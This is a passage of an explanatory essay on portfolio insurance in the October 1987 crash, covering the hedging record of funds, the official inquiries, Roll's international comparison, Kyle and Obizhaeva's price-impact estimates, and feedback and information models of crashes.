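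Rubinstein thinks the differences between programs are partly explained by the hedges they already had at the time of the crash, which mattered more than how much they traded during it. Suppose a fund held $100 million of shares and had sold futures on $50 million by Friday's close. On Monday the S&P 500 fell about 20 percent and the futures 29 percent, so the fund lost $20 million on its shares and gained about $14.5 million on its futures. A fund with the same shares that had sold futures on only $20 million gained less than $6 million on them and was down more than $14 million overall. Some of the gain on the futures would disappear once their price came back into line with the shares, but the better-hedged fund would still be well ahead, even if it had not traded at all on Monday.

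Funds without enough protection had to add it on the day of the crash, and many did not. LOR sold 2,000 futures contracts that Monday, worth about $250 million. Leland said in the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Pioneered Portfolio Insurance* that the strategy required about three times as much. "You cannot hedge in markets where you cannot transact," O'Brien said. Both men also argued that because LOR sold so little, it could not have done much to cause the crash. That may be a fair defence, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the strategy worked as designed.

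Some of the shortfall was deliberate. *Financial History* reports that at about 2:00 New York time, LOR's trader told Leland he was getting behind and needed to sell more, but added, "I think the market would go to zero if I did that." Leland told him not to sell more. The Auto Club of Southern California, which had $110 million in an LOR program, overrode a huge sell signal on Monday. Its chief financial officer expected prices to bounce, and the club waited until Tuesday and Wednesday to sell.

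The CFTC found that many firms that had been following portfolio insurance earlier in October abandoned it or cut the sales it called for. The Task Force surveyed pension funds and heard from eleven that had insurance in place on 19 October. Most had not followed the strategy in full. Some hedged late and others abandoned it altogether, although one fund sold 84 percent of its shares after 12 October. The Task Force concluded that insurance had reduced the funds' losses but mostly disappointed their managers. Seven of the eleven dropped it after the crash.

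So on Monday the strategies mostly failed to be "correct" in the narrowest sense, which is carrying out the rule as written. The Auto Club disobeyed its rule, while LOR tried to follow its own but held back when it saw the state of the market. But a program designed to trade one day late may have followed its rule perfectly. On Monday it sold enough to cover Friday's fall, as designed, and had no protection against Monday's.

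The more demanding standard was that the rule delivers the promised result as long as prices do not react to it. The crash did not disprove that mathematical claim, but the claim was little use to a fund that still had to sell on Monday. Prices fell too fast that day for funds to trade at each level, and insurers made up over 40 percent of the futures volume outside the market makers. Kidder's fund got its protection because it finished selling on Friday, when trading was still fairly orderly.

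Given what everyone else was doing, whether the rule helped a fund depended largely on whether it sold before the others. The Kidder and Merrill funds benefited from the rule. A fund that sold futures late on Monday had to accept a price far below the value of the shares it was trying to protect. The Auto Club probably did better by breaking the rule than it would have done by obeying it near Monday's close, but worse than if it had obeyed it on Monday morning. The insurers could not all have sold early, because together they had far more to sell than the market could absorb.

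The failure to follow the rule may also have spared the market some harm. If every program had sold everything its formula required, insurers would have tried to sell roughly $7 billion to $17 billion more over those few days. LOR's trader held back because he could see how his own orders might affect the price, which the formula did not account for.

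## Whether portfolio insurance caused the crash

By early 1988 the investigators roughly agreed on how much portfolio insurers had sold but disagreed about how those sales had affected prices. Some thought portfolio insurance had turned an ordinary fall into a crash, while others, including its inventors, thought the sales were far too small to matter much.

### The official inquiries

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms was the inquiry most critical of portfolio insurance, but even it did not treat portfolio insurance as the only cause of the crash. It had sixty days to report and spent little of that time on why prices began to fall. It accepted the trade deficit and the takeover bill as triggers and asked what had made the fall so much worse. It blamed a chain of selling in which insurers sold mechanically and a few mutual funds sold because their customers were withdrawing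 money. Hedge funds and other aggressive traders expected more of this and sold too, which led the insurers and mutual funds to sell again. On Monday 19 October, large sales by a few mutual funds came to about $900 million, a little under half of what three insurers sold in shares.

The SEC's staff similarly concluded, in a passage Shiller quotes, that futures and the strategies that used them were not the "sole cause" but "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines". *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) reports that months before the crash, SEC staff had described a collapse driven by portfolio insurance and dismissed it as a remote possibility.

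The futures regulator, the CFTC, disagreed. Its staff tested the "cascade theory" (CFTC news release, 1988), which holds that index arbitrage carries the insurers' futures selling to the share market, lowering share prices and making the insurers sell again.

In November 1987 the CFTC's staff estimated that portfolio insurers had made 12 to 24 percent of the sales of S&P 500 futures on 19 October, and that index arbitrage had accounted for about 9 percent of the New York Stock Exchange's volume. On less hectic days arbitrage usually accounted for about 20 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash*. The CFTC's final report lowered arbitrage's share on 19 October to 6.2 percent, or 37.5 million shares. In the first half hour that day, one mutual fund group sold 17.5 million shares, nearly three times as many as the arbitrageurs did.

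The timing did not fit the theory well either. Arbitrage was heavy from 14 to 19 October, and insurers sold futures heavily from 16 to 20 October, so the two could have reinforced each other only on Friday the 16th and Monday the 19th. On Friday, most of the arbitrage came in the last hour, when some index options and futures were expiring, while insurers sold throughout the day. On Monday, prices kept falling after arbitrage dropped off at 2:00, and futures prices did not fall fastest when insurers were selling the most futures.

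The staff also argued that if trading techniques had pushed shares below what investors thought they were worth, prices should soon have bounced back, but they did not. On 26 October the Dow fell 157 points, although the firms in the survey reported no index arbitrage that day. It closed only 55 points above its close on the day of the crash. The staff concluded that "a massive change in investors' perceptions" had set off the selling.

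This is good evidence against a cascade in which insurers and arbitrageurs took turns selling, but weaker evidence that the insurers did little harm. The staff pointed out that arbitrageurs sold less on Monday than other traders using computers to sell whole baskets of shares, whose sales came to nearly 52 million shares. But the staff's figures show that 39.9 million of those shares came from portfolio insurers selling directly in New York. Together, the insurers and arbitrageurs sold about 77 million shares, nearly 13 percent of the day's volume.

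The timing argument assumes that prices fall when the insurers sell, but traders who expect those sales can sell first, as the Task Force found some had done. Shiller notes that Grossman and Leland both proposed more sophisticated versions of the theory, in which the stages of the cascade happen all at once. Comparing sales and prices every half hour would not detect such a cascade.

Whether the market failed to recover depends largely on the starting date. The CFTC staff measured from 1 October and found that the market had regained less than a quarter of its losses by the end of the year. But by then the Dow was about 200 points above its close on 19 October, so it had regained roughly 40 percent of what it lost that Monday. Some of Monday's fall may therefore have been an overreaction. Prices could also have stayed low because the crash itself made investors more cautious, whatever had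 caused it.

The GAO (1988), Congress's investigative agency, reported that most experts blamed the crash on a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors and thought it would be hard to isolate any one of them.

### Why did other countries fall too?

Countries with little or no program trading also crashed, which is hard to explain if portfolio insurance caused the crash. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 fell more than 20 percent in October. The American fall was the fifth smallest when measured in local currencies and the 11th smallest when measured in a common currency.

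The sharp falls began in Asian markets outside Japan on 19 October, local time, several hours before New York opened. Some European markets followed, then North America, and finally Japan.

Roll also checked whether a country's trading arrangements were related to the size of its market's fall. Markets in countries with computer-directed trading had fallen less than those in countries without it. By far the best predictor was a market's beta, which measures how strongly it usually moves with a world index. A market with a beta of 1.2 would typically fall 12 percent when the world index falls 10 percent. Roll estimated the betas from monthly returns between 1981 and September 1987, so the crash could not influence them. He concluded that each market's fall in October could have been its normal response to a worldwide fall.

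In a later paper, *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies*, he called the similarity across countries "uncanny" and thought it cast doubt on explanations that involve only one country.

But betas show how a worldwide fall was divided among countries, not where it began. If heavy selling in New York frightened investors everywhere, the markets with high betas would still have fallen furthest. Kyle and Obizhaeva similarly argue, in reply to Roll, that markets are connected, so heavy selling in one can lower prices in others. Their example is from January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale sold €50 billion of European index futures that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had bought without permission. Markets in which the bank sold nothing behaved much like the markets in which it sold futures.

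*Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui, 1988) also provides direct evidence from Japan. Asked what had been on their minds, Japanese institutional investors mainly cited the fall in American share prices. The paper suggests that events in the United States were the immediate cause of the crash in Japan.

The early falls elsewhere in Asia do not rule out an American origin, because New York had already dropped about 10 percent between Wednesday and Friday, and investors in Hong Kong or Singapore had the whole weekend to consider that drop. But portfolio insurers sold much less in those three days than on Monday, so even if the worldwide fall began in New York, that would not show that portfolio insurance caused it.

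Roll's strongest evidence is probably that stock markets with no portfolio insurers of their own could lose a fifth of their value that month, and that many of them lost more than the American market. The replies explain how a fall could spread from New York, but not why so many markets fell further than New York did.

### Investors who sold without a program

Shiller objected that portfolio insurance was a small part of a much older practice of selling when prices fall. He surveyed American investors right after the crash and received answers from 605 individuals and 284 institutions. Of the institutions, 5.5 percent said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2 percent had some kind of stop-loss policy, meaning a plan to sell if prices fell by a certain amount. Of the wealthy individuals, who were certainly not running formal insurance programs, 10.1 percent also had such a policy.

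Shiller argues that nobody needs a computer to know that selling shares reduces risk, so funds that bought a formal program might have sold in October anyway. He thinks the formal programs could have helped in one way, because other traders can work out how to profit by taking the other side of a published, predictable method.

Shiller gives more weight to investors' state of mind. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the few days before 19 October. He also asked how important various news stories had been to them that day and left a space for any he had not listed. Of the 90 individuals who filled it in, 33 percent wrote about excessive debt, as did 20 percent of the 55 institutions. No individual and only three institutions mentioned the takeover bill, which the Task Force considered a trigger. He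 argues that many people already had a crash in mind and decided it had begun when prices dropped in the week before.

The survey is limited as evidence about the insurers because it counts investors rather than dollars. If all 284 institutions answered the question, 5.5 percent is about 16 of them, but just three insurers sold $2.8 billion of futures on Monday. A few very large funds could move the market a long way while making up a small share of the survey's respondents.

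The answers about the takeover bill also weaken the Task Force's account less than they seem to. Specialists in takeover stocks could have started the fall on 14 October, and everyone else could have reacted to the falling prices without knowing or caring about the bill.

Stop-loss investors, such as those who decide to sell everything after a 10 percent loss, add to a fall in much the same way as portfolio insurers do. If there were many such investors, formal portfolio insurance deserves less of the blame, but selling in response to falling prices may deserve more. The official totals for portfolio insurance leave most of these investors out. Shiller also acknowledges that publicity for portfolio insurance may have encouraged more investors to adopt stop-loss habits, in which case some of their selling was an indirect effect of the product.

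### One share in 500

In a 1988 paper that Kyle and Obizhaeva quote, Leland and Rubinstein defended portfolio insurance by calculating that insurers sold only 0.2 percent of the value of the American stock market on 19 October. They asked, "Could sales of 1 in every 500 shares lead to a decline of 20%?"

Economists measure this relationship with the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people are willing to hold divided by the percentage change in price. If a sale of 0.2 percent lowers prices by 20 percent, the elasticity is 0.01. Leland and Rubinstein thought that was absurdly low for a market reputed to be among the most liquid in the world.

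Most research at the time suggested that portfolio insurers sold too little to cause the crash. Economists had studied what happens when a large shareholder sells, or when a company joins or leaves the S&P 500 and index funds have to trade its shares. They generally found that selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowered the price by no more than 1 percent. The insurers' total sales from 15 to 20 October were about 0.63 percent of the market's value, so they should have lowered prices by about 0.63 percent at most. Using a theoretical model, Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz also found a small effect, about a hundred times smaller than the actual fall.

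In another paper, Rubinstein gave a less extreme figure, estimating that portfolio insurance accounted for perhaps 12 percent of the dollar change in net sold positions on 19 October. He doubted that this was substantial when investors were also worried about the trade and budget deficits, the falling dollar and whether the market system would hold up.

Leland and Rubinstein trusted the usual estimates of price impact and concluded that the sales were too small to explain such a huge fall. The Task Force had noticed the same mismatch, but inferred from the size of the fall that the market was much less liquid than people had thought.

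The inventors' calculation compares the sales with all the shares in existence, but most owners of the other 499 shares were not waiting with cash to buy the one for sale. It would be more useful to compare the sales with the money available to buy that day, but nobody has that figure. Comparing them with trading volume makes the insurers look much more important, since they made over 40 percent of Monday's futures trades, excluding those by market makers. But that percentage does not settle whether they caused the crash either, because it doesn't measure how far each sale moved the price.

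### Measuring the market in trading time

The most detailed answer to the inventors comes from Kyle, who had worked on the Task Force's staff, and Obizhaeva. They accept much of the research on individual shares but think economists applied it to the whole market in the wrong way.

Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that selling 5 percent of a day's volume can do more damage in a huge market than in a small one, because a day is the wrong unit for comparing them. They measure time by the arrival of "bets", independent decisions to buy or sell that an investor may carry out in one order or many. They suppose that a new bet arrives about every four minutes for a company near the bottom of the S&P 500. For the whole American market, including futures, one arrives about every second.

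So the whole market receives about as many bets in one day as the single share does in 225 trading days. Selling 5 percent of the market's daily volume is then like selling 5 percent of the share's daily volume every day for 225 trading days, which most people would expect to move the share's price.

The 225 comes from their rule that the speed of trading rises with the two-thirds power of dollar volume times volatility. In their example, the whole market has 6,750 times the dollar volume of the single share and half its volatility, so the product is 3,375 times as large, and 3,375 to the two-thirds power is 225. The price effect of selling a given fraction of daily volume rises with the cube root of 3,375, which is 15, and they halve this because the market is half as volatile. Selling a quarter of a day's volume would lower the price of the single share by 1.25 percent and the whole market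 by about 9.4 percent.

To set the size of the effect, they used more than 400,000 orders from 2001 to 2005, when institutions were moving money from one fund manager to another. These orders are useful because the change of manager causes them, rather than news about the shares. The resulting formula is:

x = 0.0005 × (V ÷ $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ ÷ 2%)^(4/3) × q

percentage fall = 100 × (1 − e^(−x))

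V is normal daily trading in 2005 dollars, σ is daily volatility, and q is the amount sold as a percentage of normal daily volume.

For 1987, Kyle and Obizhaeva count $10.48 billion of futures and $3.27 billion of shares sold by insurers between 15 and 20 October, for a total of $13.75 billion. Normal daily trading in futures and New York shares together was $20.57 billion, or about $31.7 billion in 2005 dollars, so q is 66.84. Daily volatility was 1.35 percent. The formula becomes:

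x = 0.0005 × 9.25 × 0.592 × 66.84 = 0.183

That gives a predicted fall of about 17 percent, or 16.77 percent in Kyle and Obizhaeva's more exact calculation. From 14 to 20 October, the Dow fell 32 percent and the futures about 40 percent. The insurers' recorded sales would therefore explain about half of the fall in the Dow. Kyle and Obizhaeva conclude that the insurers played a "dominant role", and suggest that bad news and the breakdown of index arbitrage may help explain the rest.

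But 16.77 percent is the highest of their estimates based on total sales. It uses volume and volatility from the month before the crash. Estimates using longer periods, up to a year, are as low as 11.87 percent. Subtracting the insurers' purchases from their sales gives estimates of 9.71 to 13.78 percent.

The shape of the formula matters far more. In Kyle and Obizhaeva's version, doubling a sale roughly doubles its effect. Many researchers prefer a square-root formula, in which doubling the sale increases the effect by only about 40 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva acknowledge that the square-root version fits orders for individual shares somewhat better overall, although theirs does slightly better for the very largest orders in the most active shares. For 1987, the square-root version predicts a fall of only 1.3 percent. The average order in their data was about 4 percent of a day's volume,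 compared with 67 percent for the insurers, so the data are little help in determining which version applies to a crash.

They also tried both formulas on four other episodes:

| Episode | Amount sold, % of a day's volume | Linear prediction | Square-root prediction | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929, sales by investors who had borrowed to buy shares | 265% | 46.4% | 3.9% | 25% |
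| October 1987, portfolio insurers | 67% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 32% |
| 22 October 1987, futures sold by the investor George Soros | 2.3% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 22% |
| January 2008, Société Générale | 28% | 10.8% | 0.7% | 9.4% |
| May 2010, one large seller of futures | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

The linear formula is closer in every case except 1929, and its prediction for 2008 is very accurate. For 1929 both formulas miss by about 21 percentage points, with the linear one predicting almost twice the actual fall. For Soros and for 2010, the linear formula predicts far too small a fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the speed of selling explains much of these errors, since the 1929 sales continued for weeks while the other two sellers finished within minutes. That is plausible, but they are explaining the errors after the fact, because the formula has no term for speed.

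Kyle and Obizhaeva also made a calculation using only information available before the crash. In July 1987, Leland told a committee of the House of Representatives that a 100-point drop in the Dow, about 4 percent at the time, could require insurers to sell $4 billion. He expected the sales to take two or three days and to make up only 3 to 4 percent of trading in stocks and derivatives. Kyle and Obizhaeva put the $4 billion into their formula, along with that month's volume and volatility. The formula predicted that the sales would push prices down almost another 4 percent, enough to require insurers to sell nearly $4 billion more. If they are right, the market was already close to the point where a fall could sustain itself.

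### Sole cause, amplifier or minor factor

The evidence does not support the claim that portfolio insurance alone caused the crash. Prices began falling on news, before portfolio insurers had sold much, and markets around the world fell along with New York. Even by Kyle and Obizhaeva's highest estimate, portfolio insurance explains only about half of the fall in American prices.

It is harder to rule out that portfolio insurance played only a minor role. If the square-root formula still holds for sales as large as those of October 1987, the insurers' direct effect was about 1 percentage point out of 32. But that estimate assumes the market was working fairly normally, and it was not. Stocks also rallied on Tuesday while futures trading was halted, which suggests the insurers' selling had more than a minor effect. The halt stopped most of them from selling, but it also hid an alarming futures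 price, which may have contributed to the rally.

The best-supported view is that portfolio insurance amplified a fall that had other causes. The SEC staff reached a similar conclusion, as did Harris, an academic whose paper Lehn reviewed. Harris thought that bad economic news triggered the crash and that the "misuse" of portfolio insurance made it worse.

It is still uncertain how much worse portfolio insurance made the crash. Depending on the formula, the estimated effect of the insurers' own sales ranges from about 1 to 17 percentage points. The formulas do not separately count sales by traders who sold ahead of the insurers or by investors with informal stop-loss rules. Nobody can rerun the week of the crash without the insurers, so any figure depends on a model of how prices respond when many investors sell at once.

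## How identical hedging moves the price it reacts to

The dispute over 1987 was about how far prices fall when investors sell a given amount. This matters more for portfolio insurance than for an ordinary sale, because insurers respond to the fall they cause by selling more. A small calculation illustrates how much these further sales can add to the fall, though it is not an estimate for 1987.

### The feedback gain

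Suppose bad news lowers share prices by s percent. The insurers sell, prices fall further, and the insurers sell again. If each fall is a fixed fraction g of the one before, the total fall is:

s + s × g + s × g² + … = s ÷ (1 − g)

The fraction g is the feedback gain, the further price fall caused by the selling that a first fall of 1 percent triggers. It is the product of three numbers:

g = k × f × h

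Here k is the percentage fall in price when investors sell 1 percent of the market, f is the insured share of the market, and h is the percentage of the insured value that insurers sell after a 1 percent fall.

Let f be 2 percent, or $60 billion in a market worth $3 trillion, and let h be 2.5, as in the earlier example of a fund copying a put. After a 1 percent fall, insurers sell 0.05 percent of the market. If k is 1, g is 0.05, and a first fall of 4 percent grows to 4.2 percent. If k is 10, g is 0.5, and the same first fall grows to 8 percent. If k is 20, g is 1, and each round of selling causes another just as large, so the fall does not die out.

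Suppose only one client, with $100 million, follows the rule. Even with k at 10, g is about 0.0008, and a 4 percent fall becomes 4.003 percent. Six hundred such clients would bring g to 0.5. A vendor who tried the rule on one client would see almost the same result whether k was 1 or 20, but with k at 20, the same rule in 600 accounts could start a collapse.

The result also depends on the insurers all trading the same way. If other funds worth 2 percent of the market bought as many shares after each fall as the insurers sold, the orders would cancel out and g would be zero.

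In *Portfolio Insurance Revisited*, a panel discussion published by Derivatives Strategy in 2000, Rubinstein recalls that when he and Leland, the strategy's inventors, first talked about the idea in 1976, one of them asked, "Gee, what happens if everybody wants to do this?" They believed it would make markets more volatile, which Rubinstein did not consider a bad thing, but he did not expect it to lead to a crash. That view would be reasonable if the gain stayed well below 1.

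### Where the fall stops

The simple formula treats h as constant, but under the actual rule it changes with the price. Suppose every insurer copies the put from the earlier example, with a floor of 100, a year to run and volatility of 16 percent. The price starts at 100, and then news arrives that would lower it to 99 if there were no insurers. With f still at 2 percent, the price settles at these levels:

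| k | Gain at the start | Price without insurers | Price with insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 99 | 98.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99 | 98.0 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 99 | 95.8 |
| 20 | 1 | 99 | 83.9 |

Raising k from 10 to 15 lowers the final price by about two points, but raising it from 15 to 20 lowers it by another twelve. In the last row the fall stops near 84 because the funds have sold about 70 percent of their shares by then, and each further drop requires a smaller sale.

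The gain can also rise even if no one new buys insurance. With one month left instead of a year, h is about 8.6, so the gain reaches 1 at a value of k below 6. Estimates of price impact in October 1987 imply values of k from 1 or less to more than 20, a range too wide to show which row of the table is closest to what happened.

### How using the theory changes the market

The insurers' trades can also undermine the assumptions behind their rule. If k is 10, news moves the price about twice as far as it would without those trades, so volatility rises from 16 percent towards 32. As in the earlier example, that roughly doubles the cost of copying a put. If the funds notice and use a higher volatility in their formula, they sell less after each fall, and volatility settles at about 24 percent. Copying the put then costs about $9.55 instead of the planned $6.38.

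The sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls this kind of effect "counterperformativity", meaning that using a theory makes the market less like the theory. Portfolio insurance is a natural candidate because heavy selling by the insurers could destroy the low trading costs and continuous prices that, as Rubinstein noted, every program needs. It is harder to show that this happened in 1987, because a worldwide fall with other causes could also have made trading expensive and left gaps between prices.

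### Why the buyers were not ready

Standard theory gives little reason to expect a large k. In Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review for the British government, Leland uses the capital asset pricing model, in which investors hold shares according to their risk and expected return. With reasonable numbers, the model gives an elasticity of demand of about 17, which means a k of about 0.06 and a gain in the example of only 0.003. But if the insurers' sales alone caused the 20 percent fall on 19 October, k must have been about 100.

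Grossman offered an explanation for a large k before the crash, in the paper he published in 1988. Someone has to buy what the insurers sell, and the buyers need to keep money available in advance. His model has three dates:

1. A fraction f of investors adopt portfolio insurance. At the same time, traders he calls market timers decide how much capital, M, to keep free for buying when prices are temporarily low. They could put the money into something else, such as mortgages, but then they could not get it back quickly.
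2. News arrives, and the insurers trade as their rule requires.
3. The price returns to the level that the news about the shares justifies.

At the second date, the price has to move until investors together want to hold all the shares:

X + (1 − f) × Y + f × Z = 100 percent

X is the market timers' demand, which depends on M. Y is buy-and-hold investors' demand, which changes little with the price. Z is the insurers' demand, which drops when the price drops. After bad news, the market timers therefore have to buy most of what the insurers sell. The less capital they have kept free, the further the price must fall.

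If the market timers know f, they can keep enough capital ready, and prices stay fairly stable as long as doing so is cheap. If they don't know f but a real put trades on an exchange, they can infer f from the put's price. If the put is cheap when many people want insurance, investors who would otherwise copy a put buy the real one, because it costs less and removes the risk that they can't carry out the trades. Their buying raises its price. If the put is too expensive, traders sell it and cover themselves by copying it, which lowers its price.

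When investors use only copied puts, market timers have to guess how many are insured. Grossman gives an example in which there is an even chance that most investors use insurance or that none do. Market timers can't tell which is true, so they keep an average amount of capital, which sits idle if nobody is insured and runs out if most investors are. Their average profit is also lower, so they may keep less capital overall. In the earlier formula, k is larger than it needed to be when f is large.

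This also limits the floors vendors can honestly offer. Combined insurance sales push the price down to some level, and no vendor can promise to sell above it. In the last row of the table, a vendor could not have promised all its clients that they would get out at 95.

Grossman noted that traders can infer how much portfolio insurance is in use from past price volatility, provided that its use changes slowly. That condition was doubtful in 1986 and 1987, when interest in portfolio insurance was growing fast. A greater problem is that his model assumes a full recovery at the third date, whereas by the end of 1987 the Dow had regained only about 40 percent of its loss on 19 October.

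Real puts would not eliminate the selling either. As Leland points out in the Foresight review, a bank that sells a put usually protects itself by selling shares as prices fall, just as a portfolio insurer does. Jacobs made the same objection in Derivatives Strategy's panel discussion. William Brodsky, who ran the Chicago Board Options Exchange, replied that options had made the stock market more liquid. Both could be right if options help on ordinary days and their sellers' hedging does damage on rare bad ones, and a traded put would still give warning in either case.

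*Program Trading and Market Volatility* (Grossman, 1988) compared ten months of daily figures from the New York Stock Exchange and found no relation between a day's volatility and the amount of program trading. This is evidence against a large, steady effect of computer-directed trading. It is weaker evidence about portfolio insurance, because program trading also includes index arbitrage, and because a gain that gets close to 1 on only a few days would hardly affect a correlation over ten months.

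### When a sale looks like bad news

In Grossman's model, the buyers lack money. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) models another explanation, in which buyers have money but do not want to buy because they think the sellers know something they don't. This is a possible answer to the question Leland and Rubinstein asked in 1988 of how selling one share in 500 could lower prices by 20 percent.

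The model has two groups of informed traders. Traders in the first group each have imprecise private information about what the shares are really worth. Traders in the second group can partly tell whether a wave of sales comes from investors with bad news or from investors who need to sell for other reasons. Portfolio insurers also trade in this market, and some other investors sell for reasons that nobody can observe.

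Each informed trader decides how many shares to hold with the same formula:

shares wanted = (expected value − price) ÷ (risk aversion × uncertainty)

Everyone can see the price and knows that it partly reflects other people's information, so a falling price lowers traders' estimate of what the shares are worth. Suppose the price starts at that estimate and must end up $1 below it to attract enough buyers for a block of shares. If the estimate stays the same, a $1 fall is enough. But if traders lower their estimate by 90 cents for every dollar the price falls, a $1 fall makes the shares only 10 cents cheaper relative to the estimate, and the price has to fall $10 to attract the same buyers.

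How far the price falls therefore depends on who knows why the shares are being sold. If everyone knows that the sale has nothing to do with the value of the shares, the price falls only a little. If only the second group knows, the fall is moderate, even when that group is small, because its members step in and buy. If nobody knows, even a small sale can lower the price a lot. In a numerical example that Leland cites in the Foresight review, selling affects the price almost 99 percent less if buyers know that the sellers were forced to sell.

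So far this explains a steep fall in price but not a sudden jump. Without portfolio insurance, a slightly larger sale in the model always leads to a slightly lower price. The jump comes from adding insurers whose sales nobody recognises. Investors normally want more shares as the price falls, which keeps the market stable, but insurers want fewer. With enough insurers, total demand can fall along with the price over part of the price range, and the market can then balance at more than one price.

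The earlier example has this property when k is 20. Suppose slightly good news would raise the price to 100.05 in a market without insurers. With insurers, the market can balance at about 102, where they have bought shares, or at about 91, where they have sold. It can also balance near 96, but any small disturbance would push it away. If the news worsens by a tenth of a point, only one possible price remains, near 89, so a market at 102 would have to fall 13 points. Krause's *Hedging and market crashes* uses supply and demand curves to illustrate the same result, that a small change in information can remove the higher price and cause a crash.

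According to figures from Gennotte and Leland's paper, reported by Jacobs (1997) in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, prices can drop 30 percent if insured assets make up 5 percent of the market and nobody else knows the insurers' plans. With the same rule and the same amount of insured money, prices drop only 1 percent if everyone is fully informed.

The 5 percent figure is higher than most estimates for 1987. Leland himself estimated that formal portfolio insurance covered 2 to 3 percent of the market. Investors with informal stop-loss rules might make up the difference, but nobody knows how much they held.

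Leland also points out that, during the crash, investors and the press searched for the news they assumed had caused it. Pension funds with cash might have bought shares at a 20 percent discount, but they stayed out because they feared that others knew something they did not. Prices did not bounce back in the following days, though they should have if the only problem had been a brief shortage of buyers. In Gennotte and Leland's model, the price can stay low even after the selling stops.

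This evidence fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Real bad news would also have frightened buyers and kept prices low. Leland himself says that the insurers traded faster than the natural buyers could respond and that market makers ran out of capital. Either could have raised k without any mistake about information.

The model also compares the market before and after a small change without following traders from one moment to the next. Traders who saw that the market was close to a jump would sell early, which might turn the jump into a slower fall. The largest effect also depends on other traders being unaware of the insurers. *Derivatives and Market Illiquidity* describes a model in which hedging reduces price impact. Hedgers' orders carry no private information, so when there are more of them, the average order reveals less and moves the price less. The results probably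 differ because the other traders in that model allow for the hedgers, while those in Gennotte and Leland's worst case do not.

### Mistakes made while prices were rising

Other investors may have started misreading portfolio insurers' trades before the crash. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, consider what happens when insurers buy in a rising market and others misunderstand why.

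In their model, traders arrive one at a time at a dealer who sets the price. Some know what the share is worth, some trade because they need cash or have cash to invest, and some follow a hedging rule. The dealer does not know how many hedgers there are. If he underestimates the number, he mistakes many of the hedgers' purchases for purchases by informed traders with good news, and raises the price too far.

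In the model, informed traders don't trade when the price is about right, and those who trade for cash often have no need to, but hedgers always trade. After many rounds with very few pauses in trading, the dealer realises that there must be more hedgers than he thought. He then reconsiders all the earlier purchases he had taken for good news, and the price drops sharply.

A crash of this kind corrects earlier overpricing, so there is no reason to expect prices to recover afterwards. It also doesn't require the hedgers to sell much during the fall, because their earlier buying has already pushed prices too high. That would help explain how a small amount of selling could accompany a large drop.

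The model depends heavily on how its hedgers behave, especially on their never pausing. It also requires dealers to have learned something important around 19 October about the amount of portfolio insurance. But Leland had testified to Congress in July about the insurers' likely sales, and the *Wall Street Journal* had described the danger a week before the crash. Dealers may have learned more from heavy selling than from the testimony, but prices also collapsed in countries where there were no insurers whose purchases anyone could have misread.

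### Announcing the trades in advance

If insurers' sales do so much damage because nobody understands them, the insurers could announce them in advance. Kidder Peabody's "sunshine trades" for LOR did this, but each announcement covered an order LOR had already decided to place.

Grossman's proposal to publish planned orders went further. An exchange could publish the total orders that would take effect if every share in the S&P 500 fell 1 percent, 2 percent and so on. Traders could then see the danger in time to raise money. He admitted that this would be harder in the futures market. Brokers there traded face to face in a crowded pit, and one who failed to carry out an announced order could blame the confusion.

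Steve Wunsch of Kidder Peabody suggested that LOR publish its planned futures trades in the *Wall Street Journal*. Rubinstein says in *Derivatives Strategy* that the firm seriously considered it but feared that people would blame the announcement if the market then moved. He adds, "But maybe we should have anyway."

Critics worried that others would trade ahead of the announced orders. If traders know that a fund must sell tomorrow, they can sell today and buy back at the lower price. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer studied this in a 1991 paper that Jacobs summarises. In their model, speculators have different information, and taking part in the market costs them something. Announcing a large order makes taking part worthwhile, and the larger the order, the more speculators trade against it.

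Both responses are plausible, and which one traders choose may depend partly on the feedback gain. Traders who expect one sale and then a recovery have good reason to buy. If they expect the sale to lower prices and set off another, they do better to sell first and buy later. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms found that aggressive traders did this in October 1987, although they were guessing at the insurers' orders rather than reading an announcement.

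Leland's best real example of a harmless announced sale comes from Japan. According to his account in the Foresight review, about a year after the crash the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT in one day. That was about four times what portfolio insurers had sold on 19 October, but the price hardly moved at the announcement or the sale. Investors knew the government was selling to privatise the company, which supports the idea that the reason for a sale matters. But unlike portfolio insurers, the government was not selling in response to a falling price, so buyers did not have to fear that a drop would lead to more sales.

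After the crash, some of the inventors tried to line up buyers before any future selling began. John O'Brien and Robert Ferguson proposed contracts in which other investors would agree to buy from the insurers at set prices if the market fell. According to Jacobs, LOR launched a fund in 1992 whose parts traded on exchanges. One part worked like a three-year put on the S&P 500, and its price would have shown how much investors wanted protection, much as Grossman had proposed. LOR hoped to raise $2 billion but got commitments for $1 billion, and the fund was not renewed when its three years ended. The product was complicated, so its failure may be weak evidence about demand for a simpler one.

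### Opaque markets without a shared selling rule

Huang and Wang (2008), in *Liquidity and Market Crashes*, object to these models of crashes because misread information can push prices up as easily as down, yet sudden crashes are more common than sudden surges. They also consider crashes temporary, whereas a fall caused by new information should last.

In their own model, nobody has private information about what the shares are worth. For every trader who needs to sell, another needs to buy, but both must pay to enter the market, so they stay out unless the need is pressing. Because they cannot trade freely, they are more cautious about holding shares, which gives sellers a stronger reason to enter than buyers. When the needs are large enough, more sellers than buyers enter all at once, and the price drops. The model explains why sudden large price moves are falls rather than rises, but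 the recovery it predicts only partly fits 1987.

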